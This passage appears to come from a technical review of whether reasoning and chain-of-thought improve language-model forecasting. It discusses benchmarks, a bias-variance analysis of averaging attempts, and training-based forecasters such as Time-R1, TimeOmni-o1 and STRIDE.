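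The supplied reasoning also draws on events from the period being forecast, such as company earnings reports. Ahamed and colleagues include these events deliberately, to get the causes right, and describe the result as an upper bound. Part of the gain could therefore come from information a real forecaster wouldn't have.

### How models' own reasoning scored

The researchers also had models write their own reasoning from past values only. Gemini 3 Pro graded it from 1 to 5 against the supplied reasoning. The table shows the published scores averaged over the ten datasets.

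| Model | Domain knowledge | Trend and seasonality | Events | Numbers follow the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The two Gemini models mostly produced numbers that followed their reasoning, but the reasoning was weak. The event scores are harsh because the models, unlike the reference, had no information about future events. Claude's 3.4 in the last column is also a sign of an execution gap, since a 3 means the numbers move in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

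In another condition, the models looked up past events and predicted future ones before forecasting. This often helped with electricity and transport, but on Bitbrains, a record of cloud server workloads, Claude's error (MASE) rose from 1.123 to 5.460. Ahamed and colleagues attribute this to "narrative bias". The workload depends on processes inside the data centre, so outside events only gave the model a story to follow. But a bad story can't be the only cause, because Claude's forecasts also followed its text less closely on this dataset, and its score for matching the two fell from 2.5 to 1.5.

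### Which step is the bottleneck?

Ashok and colleagues say the main weakness of large models is in using an explanation, while Ahamed and colleagues say models' main weakness is in producing one. In their conference slides, Ahamed and colleagues describe models as good at converting logic into numbers but poor at identifying trends and relevant events.

Differences between the benchmarks could explain this disagreement. A CiK text often gives the size and timing of the effect, so a model can explain the effect by restating the text in terms of the forecast, and most of the remaining work is execution. In TFRBench, the model has to discover what matters. The forecasting agent then receives reasoning that may contain directions as specific as a "sharp 10-15 unit spike", along with calculated trends and seasonal patterns, which make execution easier.

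If models forecast much better when given CiK's reference explanations in place of their own, that would suggest the problem was producing the explanation. Small models would be the most informative to test, since large ones already explain most tasks correctly. A program could also take the forecast a model makes without the text and apply the stated effect to it, for example by multiplying three hours by five. An accurate result would show that the model had forecast well from the history but failed to apply the effect. A fair test on TFRBench would use reasoning written without knowledge of the future and allow the same number of attempts for direct forecasts.

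Existing results suggest that models have trouble both finding the right information and using it. In *Dr-CiK* (2026), where models must find the relevant text among other documents, giving a Gemini model the correct text roughly halved its error, so finding the information is a large part of the problem. But when Qwen3.5 models received the same imperfect evidence, the 27-billion-parameter model forecast no better than the 4-billion one, so using the evidence is a separate difficulty that size didn't solve. Similarly, planning research has found some correct answers that are detectable in a model's activations but missing from its output.

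Some failures are hard to classify as errors of explanation or of execution. In an example from *World2TS* (2026), a DeepSeek model read about a storm that plausibly explained a recent fall in electricity demand. It assumed that the outages would continue, and its error was 93.1% higher than without the text. The forecast followed from the explanation, but the model was wrong about how long the effect would last. A judge who checked only the cause and direction would call this an execution failure, while one who also checked the duration would reject the explanation.

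## Can more reasoning make a prediction worse?

More reasoning can make a prediction worse by making the forecast vary more between attempts or by pushing every attempt in the same wrong direction. Averaging several attempts reduces the first kind of error but not the second. Experiments from 2025 include some clear cases of harm, but none involved forecasting a number series or a future event.

### One forecast or the average of many

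A language model's output is partly random, so it may forecast 48 on one attempt and 55 on the next. To see how this affects the error, we can write the outcome as $y = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the best possible forecast and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable noise with variance $\sigma^2$. We can write a single forecast by the model as $f = \mu + b + \eta$, where the bias $b$ is the difference between the model's average forecast on this question and $\mu$, and $\eta$ is the random part of that attempt, with variance $\tau^2$.

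The error is then $f - y = b + \eta - \varepsilon$. The two random parts average to zero and are independent of each other, so the expected squared error has only three terms:

$$E[(f-y)^2] = \sigma^2 + b^2 + \tau^2$$

Averaging $k$ independent attempts before scoring divides only the last term by $k$:

$$E[(\bar f_k-y)^2] = \sigma^2 + b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{k}$$

Suppose the noise is 4. Reasoning gives a model a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, while answering directly gives it a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 0.5.

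| Attempts averaged | Reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

A benchmark that takes one forecast per question would make reasoning look harmful, even though the average of the reasoning forecasts is closer to the truth. Repeating the test doesn't solve this if the researchers average the scores instead of the forecasts. ReC4TS, for example, reports the average MSE of three runs, which estimates the single-attempt error more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

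Attempts can also share an error that averaging can't remove. Suppose $\tau^2$ includes the effect of different prompt wordings, but a user makes all 32 attempts with the same wording. Whatever that wording does to the forecast affects all 32. If any two attempts have a correlation of $\rho$, the last term becomes

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right),$$

which never falls below $\rho\tau^2$. With a correlation of 0.5 for both methods, averaging 32 attempts gives 6.5 for reasoning and 6.3 for direct answers, so direct answering stays ahead. In this example, reasoning wins in the long run only if the correlation is below 0.4.

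"More reasoning" can mean a longer chain of thought or more chains. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* treats these as different methods that fail in different ways, and warns that comparing them by a single computing budget is misleading.

### Why self-consistency did best in ReC4TS

In ReC4TS, self-consistency was the only method that usually improved the forecasts of all three non-reasoning models. Liu and colleagues suggest that it works because forecasting means considering several possible futures and choosing the most likely one.

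A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that combining attempts reduces $\tau^2$. Forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, reduces expected squared error more than choosing the most likely future. If demand has a 60% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being 200, forecasting 100 has an expected squared error of 4,000, compared with 2,400 for forecasting the average, 140.

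The published results give the simpler explanation some support. With self-consistency, the standard deviation of the MSE over the three runs was smaller in 62 of the 96 cases and larger in 24. (These aren't the same 62 cases in which the error fell.) On three-month traffic forecasts with text, GPT-4o's MSE fell from 0.551 to 0.030, and its standard deviation fell from 0.396 to 0.010.

The two cases where self-consistency failed badly don't fit as well. Their averages and standard deviations suggest that two of the three runs went wrong in each case. A single absurd answer has little effect on a median, so either most of the sampled forecasts in those runs were absurd or the method didn't use a median.

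Liu and colleagues also tested the idea on Chronos and Moirai, two time-series foundation models that produce random samples of possible futures. The researchers treated each sample as one chain of thought and used the median as the forecast. This reduced the MSE by 20–50% compared with a single sample, and the improvement levelled off at about 32 samples.

Their "scaling law for forecasting" is roughly what the formula predicts for any model of this kind. If a foundation model is well calibrated, its samples vary as much as the outcomes do, so $\tau^2 = \sigma^2$. Without bias, one sample then has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, and the average of many samples approaches half that, $\sigma^2$. Averaging 32 samples already reduces the error by 48%. Neither model writes a chain of thought, so the curve confirms that resampling works but provides no evidence about reasoning.

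### Does reasoning add variance?

If reasoning made forecasts more variable, that could explain why reasoning models often lost in single-attempt tests. ReC4TS gives only a rough indication of whether it does. The reasoning model's MSE varied more between runs than its non-reasoning counterpart's in 52 of the 96 cases and less in 42. The difference was clear only for o1-mini, which varied more than GPT-4o in 22 of 32 cases. Three runs are too few to measure variation well, and the suspicious scores that repeat across models barely vary between runs. Liu and colleagues also didn't apply self-consistency to the reasoning models, so the results don't show how much averaging could reduce their error.

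In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured bias and variance directly, but on science questions, general knowledge and programming rather than forecasts. They had models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini attempt each question at least 30 times. On questions where the models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of the error.

Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a higher share of variance than the shorter half, but similar accuracy. However, giving the models larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that an attempt is going badly rather than the cause of it.

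Variance can also make up a larger share of the error without growing. If reasoning cuts the squared bias from 2 to 1 and leaves the variance at 1, the variance's share rises from a third to a half while the total error falls from 3 to 2.

The study confirms that averaging reduces variance. The researchers collected 320 attempts per science question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same.

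Reasoning training could also reduce variance. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites research showing that reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives, while fine-tuning on examples widens the range of approaches it tries. R1's training included both, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

Variance is a plausible cause of the reasoning models' losses, but neither ReC4TS nor *The Hot Mess of AI* shows that it is the main one. A direct test would take 32 forecasts per question with thinking on and 32 with thinking off. The spread of each set would estimate $\tau^2$. The error of each set's average would be almost entirely noise and bias. Since the noise is the same for both sets, any difference between the two errors would come almost entirely from bias.

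### Longer reasoning about students' grades

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. In one task, a model predicts a student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10 using facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. The 500 students came from a public dataset in which grades have a correlation of 0.73 with hours of study, and little or none with several of the other facts.

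Nine models made predictions with different reasoning budgets and were told to use the full budget each time. The table shows how a larger budget affected their root mean squared error, the square root of the MSE. A change counts as clear if it is larger than 0.05 and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Effect of longer reasoning | Models |
|---|---|
| Clearly worse | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |
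| Clearly better | Qwen3-32B |
| No clear trend | Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini, QwQ-32B |

The paper isn't entirely consistent, since its appendix describes all three Claude models as getting worse. R1's result also calls for some caution because the model sometimes gave a student's ID number instead of a grade, and the researchers capped errors only at 1,000. When the researchers left the length of reasoning up to the models, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse on their longer attempts.

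To find out what went wrong, Gema and colleagues measured how closely the predicted grades followed each fact about a student. Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on hours of study when it didn't reason, but longer reasoning shifted some of that weight to sleep, physical activity and stress. A longer chain of thought probably includes more reasons why each fact might matter.

This looks like a growing bias. If every chain gives sleep too much weight, averaging 32 of them won't correct that. But sleep and stress are misleading only in this dataset, and they might predict grades well in another school. The quick answers may therefore have done better partly because a simple assumption happened to fit.

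Worked examples largely solved the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model became more accurate, and only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. In the chains of thought, models looked for the students most similar to the new one and based the prediction on those students' grades.

The past values of a number series may provide similar guidance, so this failure seems more likely when a model has to weigh possible causes without any data, as it might for a one-off political event.

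### Are long chains a cause or a symptom?

Another task in the same study tested whether irrelevant material could distract the models. The prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added unrelated mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as it reasoned longer. With five distracting statements, R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest. Irrelevant news articles in a forecasting prompt could distract a model in the same way. But Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on ordinary school arithmetic.

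On the same study's logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer attempts when they had no set reasoning budget, yet larger budgets improved accuracy for several. In the longest attempts, the models often tried one possibility after another and expressed doubt about correct deductions. Confusion can therefore lengthen the reasoning, which makes long reasoning look more harmful than it is.

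A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes such cases and reports that accuracy rises with reasoning length, then falls as the output becomes repetitive.

More often, extra reasoning is merely wasteful. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the largest model's accuracy only from 95.9% to 99.4% on the easiest date calculations, but from 8.7% to 45.4% on the hardest. Unlike real forecasting questions, these calculations state everything needed to work out the answer.

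### When the model has to find the rule

Forecasting a series usually means inferring a pattern from past values, and prompting a model for a chain of thought can make it worse at this. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 non-reasoning models on nine sets of problems. In each problem, the model saw a few inputs with their outputs and had to give the output for a new input. On average, direct answers were right about five percentage points more often than answers with a prompted chain of thought.

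Two of the nine sets contain numbers. In List Function, an unstated rule turns one list of numbers into another. Direct answers were right 44.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for answers after a chain of thought. In RAVEN, the model has to complete a pattern of abstract symbols and numbers, and accuracy was 17.3% for direct answers and 7.4% with a chain of thought. A chain of thought lowered accuracy for all 16 models on RAVEN and for all but DeepSeek-V3 on List Function. On the two sets where the researchers varied the number of examples, the gap grew as they added more.

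In one List Function problem, the rule is to keep everything after the first zero, so [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22] and [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73]. Llama-3.1-405B wrote a complicated and wrong rule about numbers larger than their neighbours. A program based on that rule gave the wrong list, but the model's final answer was correct.

Zheng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the reasoning a model writes down from the pattern matching it does implicitly. They argue that a chain of thought makes the answer worse because the rule the model writes down is often wrong, and because the added text separates the examples from the answer, which makes implicit matching harder.

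One experiment tested the effect of separating the examples from the answer by having models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. Moving the chain of thought in front of the examples, so that nothing stood between them and the answer, recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all of it. On two sets of problems, models did better after reciting filler than after reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must cause some of the harm.

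The researchers found that, among List Function problems that models solved with a chain of thought, the written rule was wrong but a direct answer would have been right 7.5 times as often as the reverse.

These results are for prompted chains of thought, but models trained to reason did much better. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on the three sets where Zheng and colleagues tested reasoning models.

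| Problems | V3, direct | V3, prompted chain of thought | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC (grid puzzles) | 27.5% | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| COGS (sentences to formal notation) | 30.8% | 14.0% | 24.0% |
| RAVEN | 21.1% | 9.0% | 27.6% |

Prompting V3 to write a chain of thought roughly halved its accuracy. R1 was on average about as accurate as V3 answering directly, so writing before answering doesn't always reduce accuracy, but R1 used about 13 times as many tokens. The other two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, did worse than all four large non-reasoning models in the comparison, which didn't include their closest non-reasoning counterparts.

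In 2024, *To CoT or not to CoT?* found that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and *Mind Your Step (by Step)* found that it can hurt on tasks where deliberation also makes people worse. Many of the problems in *The Curse of CoT* are symbolic too, so whether a problem is symbolic can't be the only thing that matters. It also seems to matter whether the prompt states the rule or the model has to discover it.

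All of these problems have an exact rule and one correct answer. A noisy series may have no exact rule, and a chain of thought could make the prediction worse by leading the model to a rule that is too neat. This is a plausible extension of the findings, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test it.

### Habits that don't always help

Reasoning training may also strengthen habits that do little to improve accuracy. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* examined 15,282 answers from 15 open models. GPT-4o labelled each answer for nine behaviours, and the researchers calculated each behaviour's "lift", which is how much more often answers with the behaviour were correct than answers without it. The table shows results for three behaviours that became much more common with reasoning training. The lift figures are for text-only models.

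| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% of answers | 3–15% | +12 points |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 point |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 points |

Models tend to express uncertainty on hard questions, so the negative lift doesn't mean that expressing uncertainty causes mistakes. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared eight answers from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics problems. With thinking enabled, answers that expressed uncertainty were about as accurate as other answers to the same problem, while those that corrected a step were 27 percentage points more accurate. The paper's general conclusion that training doesn't favour the behaviours most linked to success is therefore too negative about self-correction.

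Matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest lifts in text-only models (80 points), but reasoning training barely increased it. The 80-point figure is probably inflated because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it applied the labels. It could easily have labeled confidence in a wrong answer as unjustified partly because the answer was wrong.

Self-correction may help less in forecasting than in mathematics, because a model can check a calculation by redoing it but can't check a forecast against an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The study didn't test forecasting, and the benefit varied across the tasks it did test. On MATH-500, thinking models still reached the right answer 41% of the time after at least one detected flaw in their reasoning, compared with 18% for instruct models. On a set of logic questions, thinking models did so 11% of the time, compared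 with 25% for instruct models.

### Which results hold for models of 2026?

The formula for bias and variance applies to any model, but the size of each term can change with every release. The most direct evidence of harm comes from older models. The newest models Gema and colleagues tested were the Claude 4 models and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and the strongest reasoning model Zheng and colleagues tested was R1. *The Hot Mess of AI* appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2025. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* is from August 2026, but its models have only 3 to 9 billion parameters.

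Reasoning can still hurt some newer models. In Singh and colleagues' tests, it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's success on household and spreadsheet tasks. It also made Qwen3.8-27B far too confident on System1-Arena, although it improved the model's accuracy. The harm is harder to find in stronger models. For example, reasoning barely changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6's long-range measles forecasts.

None of these newer tests checks whether longer reasoning still shifts models' attention to misleading facts. Repeating the grades task with current models would take little work, because Gema and colleagues published their data. Taking several predictions per student at each reasoning budget would also show whether any extra error came from bias or from variance.

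## Does training on the task make reasoning pay?

Training on forecasts seems to make reasoning slightly useful for number series. In two studies, reasoning lowered a trained forecaster's error by roughly 3–6%. But in the one study that tested the same model with and without reasoning, before and after training, the advantage of reasoning disappeared after training.

The idea behind this work is that reasoning models learned to reason mostly on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, so their habits may not suit forecasting. If that is why reasoning makes their forecasts worse, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts should teach it better habits, and reasoning should then improve its forecasts.

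Testing whether reasoning helps after training on the task requires comparing a trained reasoning model with a model that had the same training but answers directly. Comparing it with an untrained model isn't enough, because almost any model improves with training.

### Rewarding an accurate forecast

In *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to forecast. Their model, Time-R1, reads past values with their dates and a description of the data, reasons in text, and then writes the next values, usually 96.

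Time-R1's training starts with a warm-up in which it imitates examples of reasoning. To make the examples, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 forecast series from the training data and kept its most accurate forecast for each. They then showed DeepSeek-R1 the true values and asked it to revise its reasoning to reach those values. The warm-up used 3,000 of these revised chains. Every chain ends in the right answer, so some may contain steps that nobody could have justified in advance.

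Reinforcement learning follows. The main part of the reward depends on the forecast's mean squared error on normalised values:

$$R_{\text{MSE}} = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\,\text{MSE}}}\right)$$

A forecast scores 1 if it is perfect, 0.54 if its mean squared error (MSE) is 0.5, 0.24 if its MSE is 1, and almost nothing if its MSE is 3. The model also gets separate credit for matching the trend and the seasonal pattern, up to 0.4 for placing peaks and troughs at about the right times, and up to 0.1 for writing enough values. It loses 1 point if it leaves out the markers around its answer.

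Zhou and colleagues changed GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, because it scores each forecast only against others in its group. If all 16 forecasts in a group are poor, the best of them still gets a positive score, and the model may learn to copy the last stretch of data or predict a flat line. Their version samples 48 forecasts, keeps 16 and gives the better ones more weight. This makes the group more likely to contain a good forecast, but each forecast is still scored relative to the others. Their version did only slightly better than GRPO.

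On six of nine datasets, Time-R1 had a lower MSE than R1, foundation models and neural networks trained on the same series. It tied for the lowest on a seventh. Its lead over the next best method was often 2% or less.

### How much does the reasoning add?

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that forecasts without reasoning. In two further tests, they left Time-R1 unchanged but replaced its reasoning, either with reasoning about another sample from the same dataset or with a rewritten version that reversed its conclusions, for example by turning a rising trend into a falling one. The table shows the MSE and how much it rose.

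| Dataset | Own reasoning | No reasoning | Another sample's reasoning | Reversed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (hourly transformer data) | 5.88 | 6.06 (+3%) | 6.51 (+11%) | 6.70 (+14%) |
| ETTm2 (15-minute transformer data) | 5.67 | 5.91 (+4%) | 6.32 (+11%) | 6.52 (+15%) |
| Wind | 1,354 | 1,447 (+7%) | 1,590 (+17%) | 1,655 (+22%) |

Only the "no reasoning" column tests the hypothesis, and the differences there are small. On these three datasets, Time-R1 without reasoning kept 78%, 82% and 97% of the full model's advantage over DeepSeek-R1, so most of that advantage doesn't depend on reasoning. But the loss is enough to drop the model below TimeMixer, a conventional neural network, on all three datasets.

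The comparison may understate what reasoning contributes. The paper doesn't state whether the version without reasoning also went through the warm-up. If it did, it may have kept some of what it learned from R1's chains, as hybrid models do when a user turns thinking off.

Removing the data description from the prompt raised the error by 6%, 12% and 21%, more than removing the reasoning did. But some figures in the table with these results look like copying errors. On the wind data, removing the reward for peaks and troughs gives an MSE of 2,316.0214 and an MAE of 22.3412, while removing the dates gives 2,816.0214 and 26.3412. Separate runs would almost never share so many digits. The results for removed and altered reasoning come from a different table, which has no such repeats.

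A second comparison uses forecasts that depend on text. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) joins Qwen3.5-9B to the foundation model Chronos-2, so that the language model doesn't have to write the forecast as digits. Qwen reads a compressed form of the series and a description of an event, such as a weather report. It then writes a few sentences of reasoning and an instruction about when the event will affect the series and by how much. A small network compresses Qwen's internal states into 16 vectors, which Chronos-2 uses to produce the forecast.

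Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the reasoning examples used for training. It was given the true future values but told not to quote them. At test time, TimeOmni-o1 generates its own reasoning without those values.

Reasoning lowered the average CRPS by about 6% compared with a model trained the same way without reasoning. TimeOmni-o1 scored 0.116, so the model without reasoning must have scored about 0.123. Chronos-2, fine-tuned on the same series without any text, scored 0.129. Reasoning accounts for a little over half of the improvement over Chronos-2, and reading the text accounts for most or all of the rest.

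When the researchers replaced the event text at test time with another sample's text or an uninformative placeholder, forecast error (CRPS) rose. This shows that the forecasts depend on the text, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the text, because the model also reasoned from the replacement text.

In one example, solar output in part of Germany had peaked at 2,490–2,700 MW on three successive days, and the weather report for the next day mentioned clouds and light rain. The true peak was 1,090 MW. TimeOmni-o1 predicted 1,144 MW and the version without reasoning predicted 820 MW, so both forecasts reflected the report, but the one with reasoning better estimated the size of the effect. TimeReasoner, which prompts a reasoning model not trained on the task, predicted 2,581 MW. Its reasoning mentioned the clouds and rain but concluded that "the average is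 fine". Training may therefore narrow the execution gap, although this is a single example that the researchers chose.

In another example, the model had to weigh good and bad news about Bitcoin. The price started at 7,588 dollars and ended at 8,670. TimeOmni-o1 predicted 8,448, and the version without reasoning predicted 7,744. The headlines mention an upcoming "halving" of the reward for mining Bitcoin, which dates the case to spring 2020. Qwen3.5's training data almost certainly cover what happened next, so its reasoning may have drawn on memory.

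The benefit also depends on which time-series model the language model is paired with. With TimesFM-3.0 in place of Chronos-2, adding the language model improved the CRPS by only 4%, from 0.136 to 0.131, and the part of that gain due to reasoning is probably smaller.

### Larger gains with help from a larger model

*STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar et al., 2026) reports much larger gains on some datasets. In its system, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts an analysis of the past values. A small language model, Gemma-3-4B, reads the draft and the series, and the system averages Gemma's internal states into a single vector for Chronos-2. During training, Gemma also learns to write explanations like those of a teacher model that has seen the future values and related events. The teacher's explanations come from the same method as the reference reasoning in TFRBench.

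The researchers compared STRIDE with Chronos-2 fine-tuned on numbers alone, and with a version that received reasoning about a different sample. The table shows the MASE.

| Dataset | Chronos-2 | Fine-tuned on numbers | Swapped reasoning | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, weekly | 1.012 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.315 |
| Cloud operations | 0.647 | 0.523 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| Air quality (KDD Cup) | 1.047 | 1.045 | 0.832 | 0.721 |
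| US births, monthly | 0.633 | 0.631 | 0.834 | 0.627 |
| Retail sales | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.816 | 0.738 |

STRIDE beat fine-tuning on numbers for all five datasets, but by less than 1% on births and sales. On solar power it cut the error by 68%, which is surprising for an analysis that uses only past values. Gemini may have detected a pattern that Chronos-2 missed, or it may have used information about the dataset, which is public, from its training data. Across all of GIFT-Eval, the forecasting benchmark these datasets come from, STRIDE reduced the MASE of Chronos-2 by about 3%, from 0.698 to 0.674.

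The comparison also mixes the effect of reasoning with that of extra help, since STRIDE can use Gemini's analysis and the model trained on numbers can't. But the added capacity can't fully explain STRIDE's results. With a generic summary in place of the reasoning, the error was 1.270 on solar power and 1.093 on air quality, worse than the original Chronos-2.

### Imitation can hurt numeric answers

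Teaching a model to reason about numbers by imitation alone can make it less accurate. In *TIMETHINK*, Regmi, Pillai and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-8B to answer questions about artificial series. The first learned from answers alone and the second from worked chains of thought. The third was a copy of the second, trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows their accuracy on numeric questions, with partial credit for near misses.

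| Training | Position in the series | Counts | Sizes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 65.6 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 55.4 |
| Chains of thought | 63.8 | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.2 |
| Chains of thought, then reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 62.8 | 55.9 | 59.2 |

Regmi and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model to write long step-by-step answers, which give it more chances to make numerical mistakes, and that reinforcement learning corrects this. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the result in *Marco-o1 v2*, where small models' planning performance collapsed after they were trained on another model's reasoning chains.

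It also fits Time-R1. After the warm-up alone, its MSE was 13.22 on ETTh1 and 12.59 on ETTm2, nearly twice that of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning it had imitated. Reinforcement learning brought these errors down to 5.88 and 5.67. (The figures for the warm-up come from the table with the suspicious repeats.)

But TimeThink's final lead over the answers-only model may not come from reasoning. Its reinforcement learning stage used another 110,000 examples, and the answers-only model had no such stage. That model might have improved as much if the researchers had rewarded its direct answers in the same way.

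Rewarding numeric answers for being close to correct raised accuracy by 18.4 points, compared with 8.4 points for rewarding only exact matches. This is encouraging for forecasting, where exact matches are rare.

TimeThink doesn't forecast. Reasoning seems to help more with some questions about a series than with others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it improved TimeOmni-o1's answers in nine of 12 subject areas, mostly on questions that took several steps, such as counting events. It made answers worse in the other three, where a single judgement was enough. The VeriTime models, which are smaller and were trained by imitation and reinforcement learning, beat TimeOmni-o1 on two of seven comparable sets of questions.

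### When the answer is a probability

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest result against the hypothesis. Its model, Ibis0, estimates the probability that a biology experiment supports a hypothesis, such as that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The researchers hide that experiment's result and show the model up to 16 others, some closely related and some irrelevant. Other questions are about the genes that cancer cells need to survive and the links between genetic variants and human traits.

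Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning on up to 96,000 such problems. The reward for each question was one minus the Brier score. One version reasoned before stating a probability, and another stated it immediately. Before training, Qwen3 did better with reasoning than without. After training, that advantage disappeared, and the reasoning version did slightly worse than the other.

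A third version, which wrote no text and read the probability directly from the model's internal state, had the best Brier score (0.177). Even at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

The way the researchers built the test may be part of the explanation. Only about 9% of the drug measurements in the original data show a significant effect, but the researchers chose the questions so that half of the hypotheses are true. Probabilities based on how rarely such experiments show an effect will be too low here, as the untrained models' were. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat. Models can learn this adjustment through training without any reasoning, which may remove one of the benefits of reasoning.

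Besides learning the adjustment, the trained models became better at telling true hypotheses from false ones. This skill did not carry over well to a biological field left out of training, though their good calibration did. Training can evidently teach a model how confident to be without giving it the knowledge it needs in a new field, which fits the link between forecasting and factual recall in TimesX.

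Reasoning still had one advantage after training. The models gave extra weight to the evidence they saw first, even though the order shouldn't matter. Reasoning reduced this bias by the equivalent of about a 12% change in the odds.

Reasoning may still have helped TimeOmni-o1 because it had only about 5,000 forecasting samples, including those used for testing. With many more examples, the version without reasoning might have caught up. The tasks also differ: Ibis0 weighs short, structured results, while TimeOmni-o1 has to work out the timing and shape of an effect. Forecasting an election or a court case from long news reports might require more steps than either task.

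For real events, Levy shows that training can help a small model but not whether reasoning does. The main experiment used the 512 questions with the most trading on Polymarket. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, a model with web access, summarised the news for each question, and Levy trained Qwen2.5 models to match the market price instead of the eventual outcome. For a market probability $m$ and a forecast $p$, the reward is

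$$r = m\log p + (1-m)\log(1-p).$$

It is always highest at $p=m$, so the luck of a single outcome doesn't affect it. Luck did affect Levy's arithmetic experiment, since a second run with new coin flips came much closer than the first to the result with true answers.

After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forecasts were closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But Claude had not been trained on the task, and the summaries may already contain some of the reasoning. Forecasts that match the market can also be inaccurate, and a summariser with web access could have found the market price itself.

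### Does it matter what the reasoning contains?

When Time-R1 received another sample's reasoning, its error rose by 11–17%, so the model was using what the text said. Research on planning seems to contradict this. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to find paths through mazes, using examples that listed a search algorithm's steps before each solution. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Both did much better than models trained on solutions alone.

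Both results can be true because the swaps happened at different times. Time-R1 learned from reasoning that matched the data, so it could learn to rely on that reasoning, and wrong reasoning at test time misled it. The maze models were trained on irrelevant records throughout, so they could learn to ignore the content. They may still have benefited from the extra computation of writing more tokens before the answer.

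The 11–17% increase therefore measures how much Time-R1 relies on its reasoning. Its gain from reasoning at all is the 3–7% difference from the version without it. A forecaster trained on swapped reasoning from the start might do nearly as well as Time-R1, but Zhou and colleagues didn't train one.

Swapped reasoning can still be partly right, because two samples from the same dataset may share a daily cycle. This could explain why Time-R1 did even worse with reversed reasoning than with swapped reasoning, and why swapped reasoning worked almost as well as matched reasoning on STRIDE's cloud data (0.431 against 0.429). On births and sales data, however, swapped reasoning was worse than no reasoning.

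Zhang and colleagues tested the content more precisely by changing only the stated size of an effect in the instruction to the forecaster. They tried five wordings, from a peak at "only a small fraction" of the usual high level to one well above it. The wording for the largest peak produced a higher peak than the wording for the smallest in 97% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This shows that the forecaster follows instructions, but because Claude wrote the ones they edited, it doesn't show that TimeOmni-o1 writes good ones.

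An explanation given with a forecast may also have played no part in producing it. STRIDE makes its forecast from Gemma's internal states while Gemma processes Gemini's draft. Gemma writes the final explanation separately, so changing that explanation would not change the forecast.
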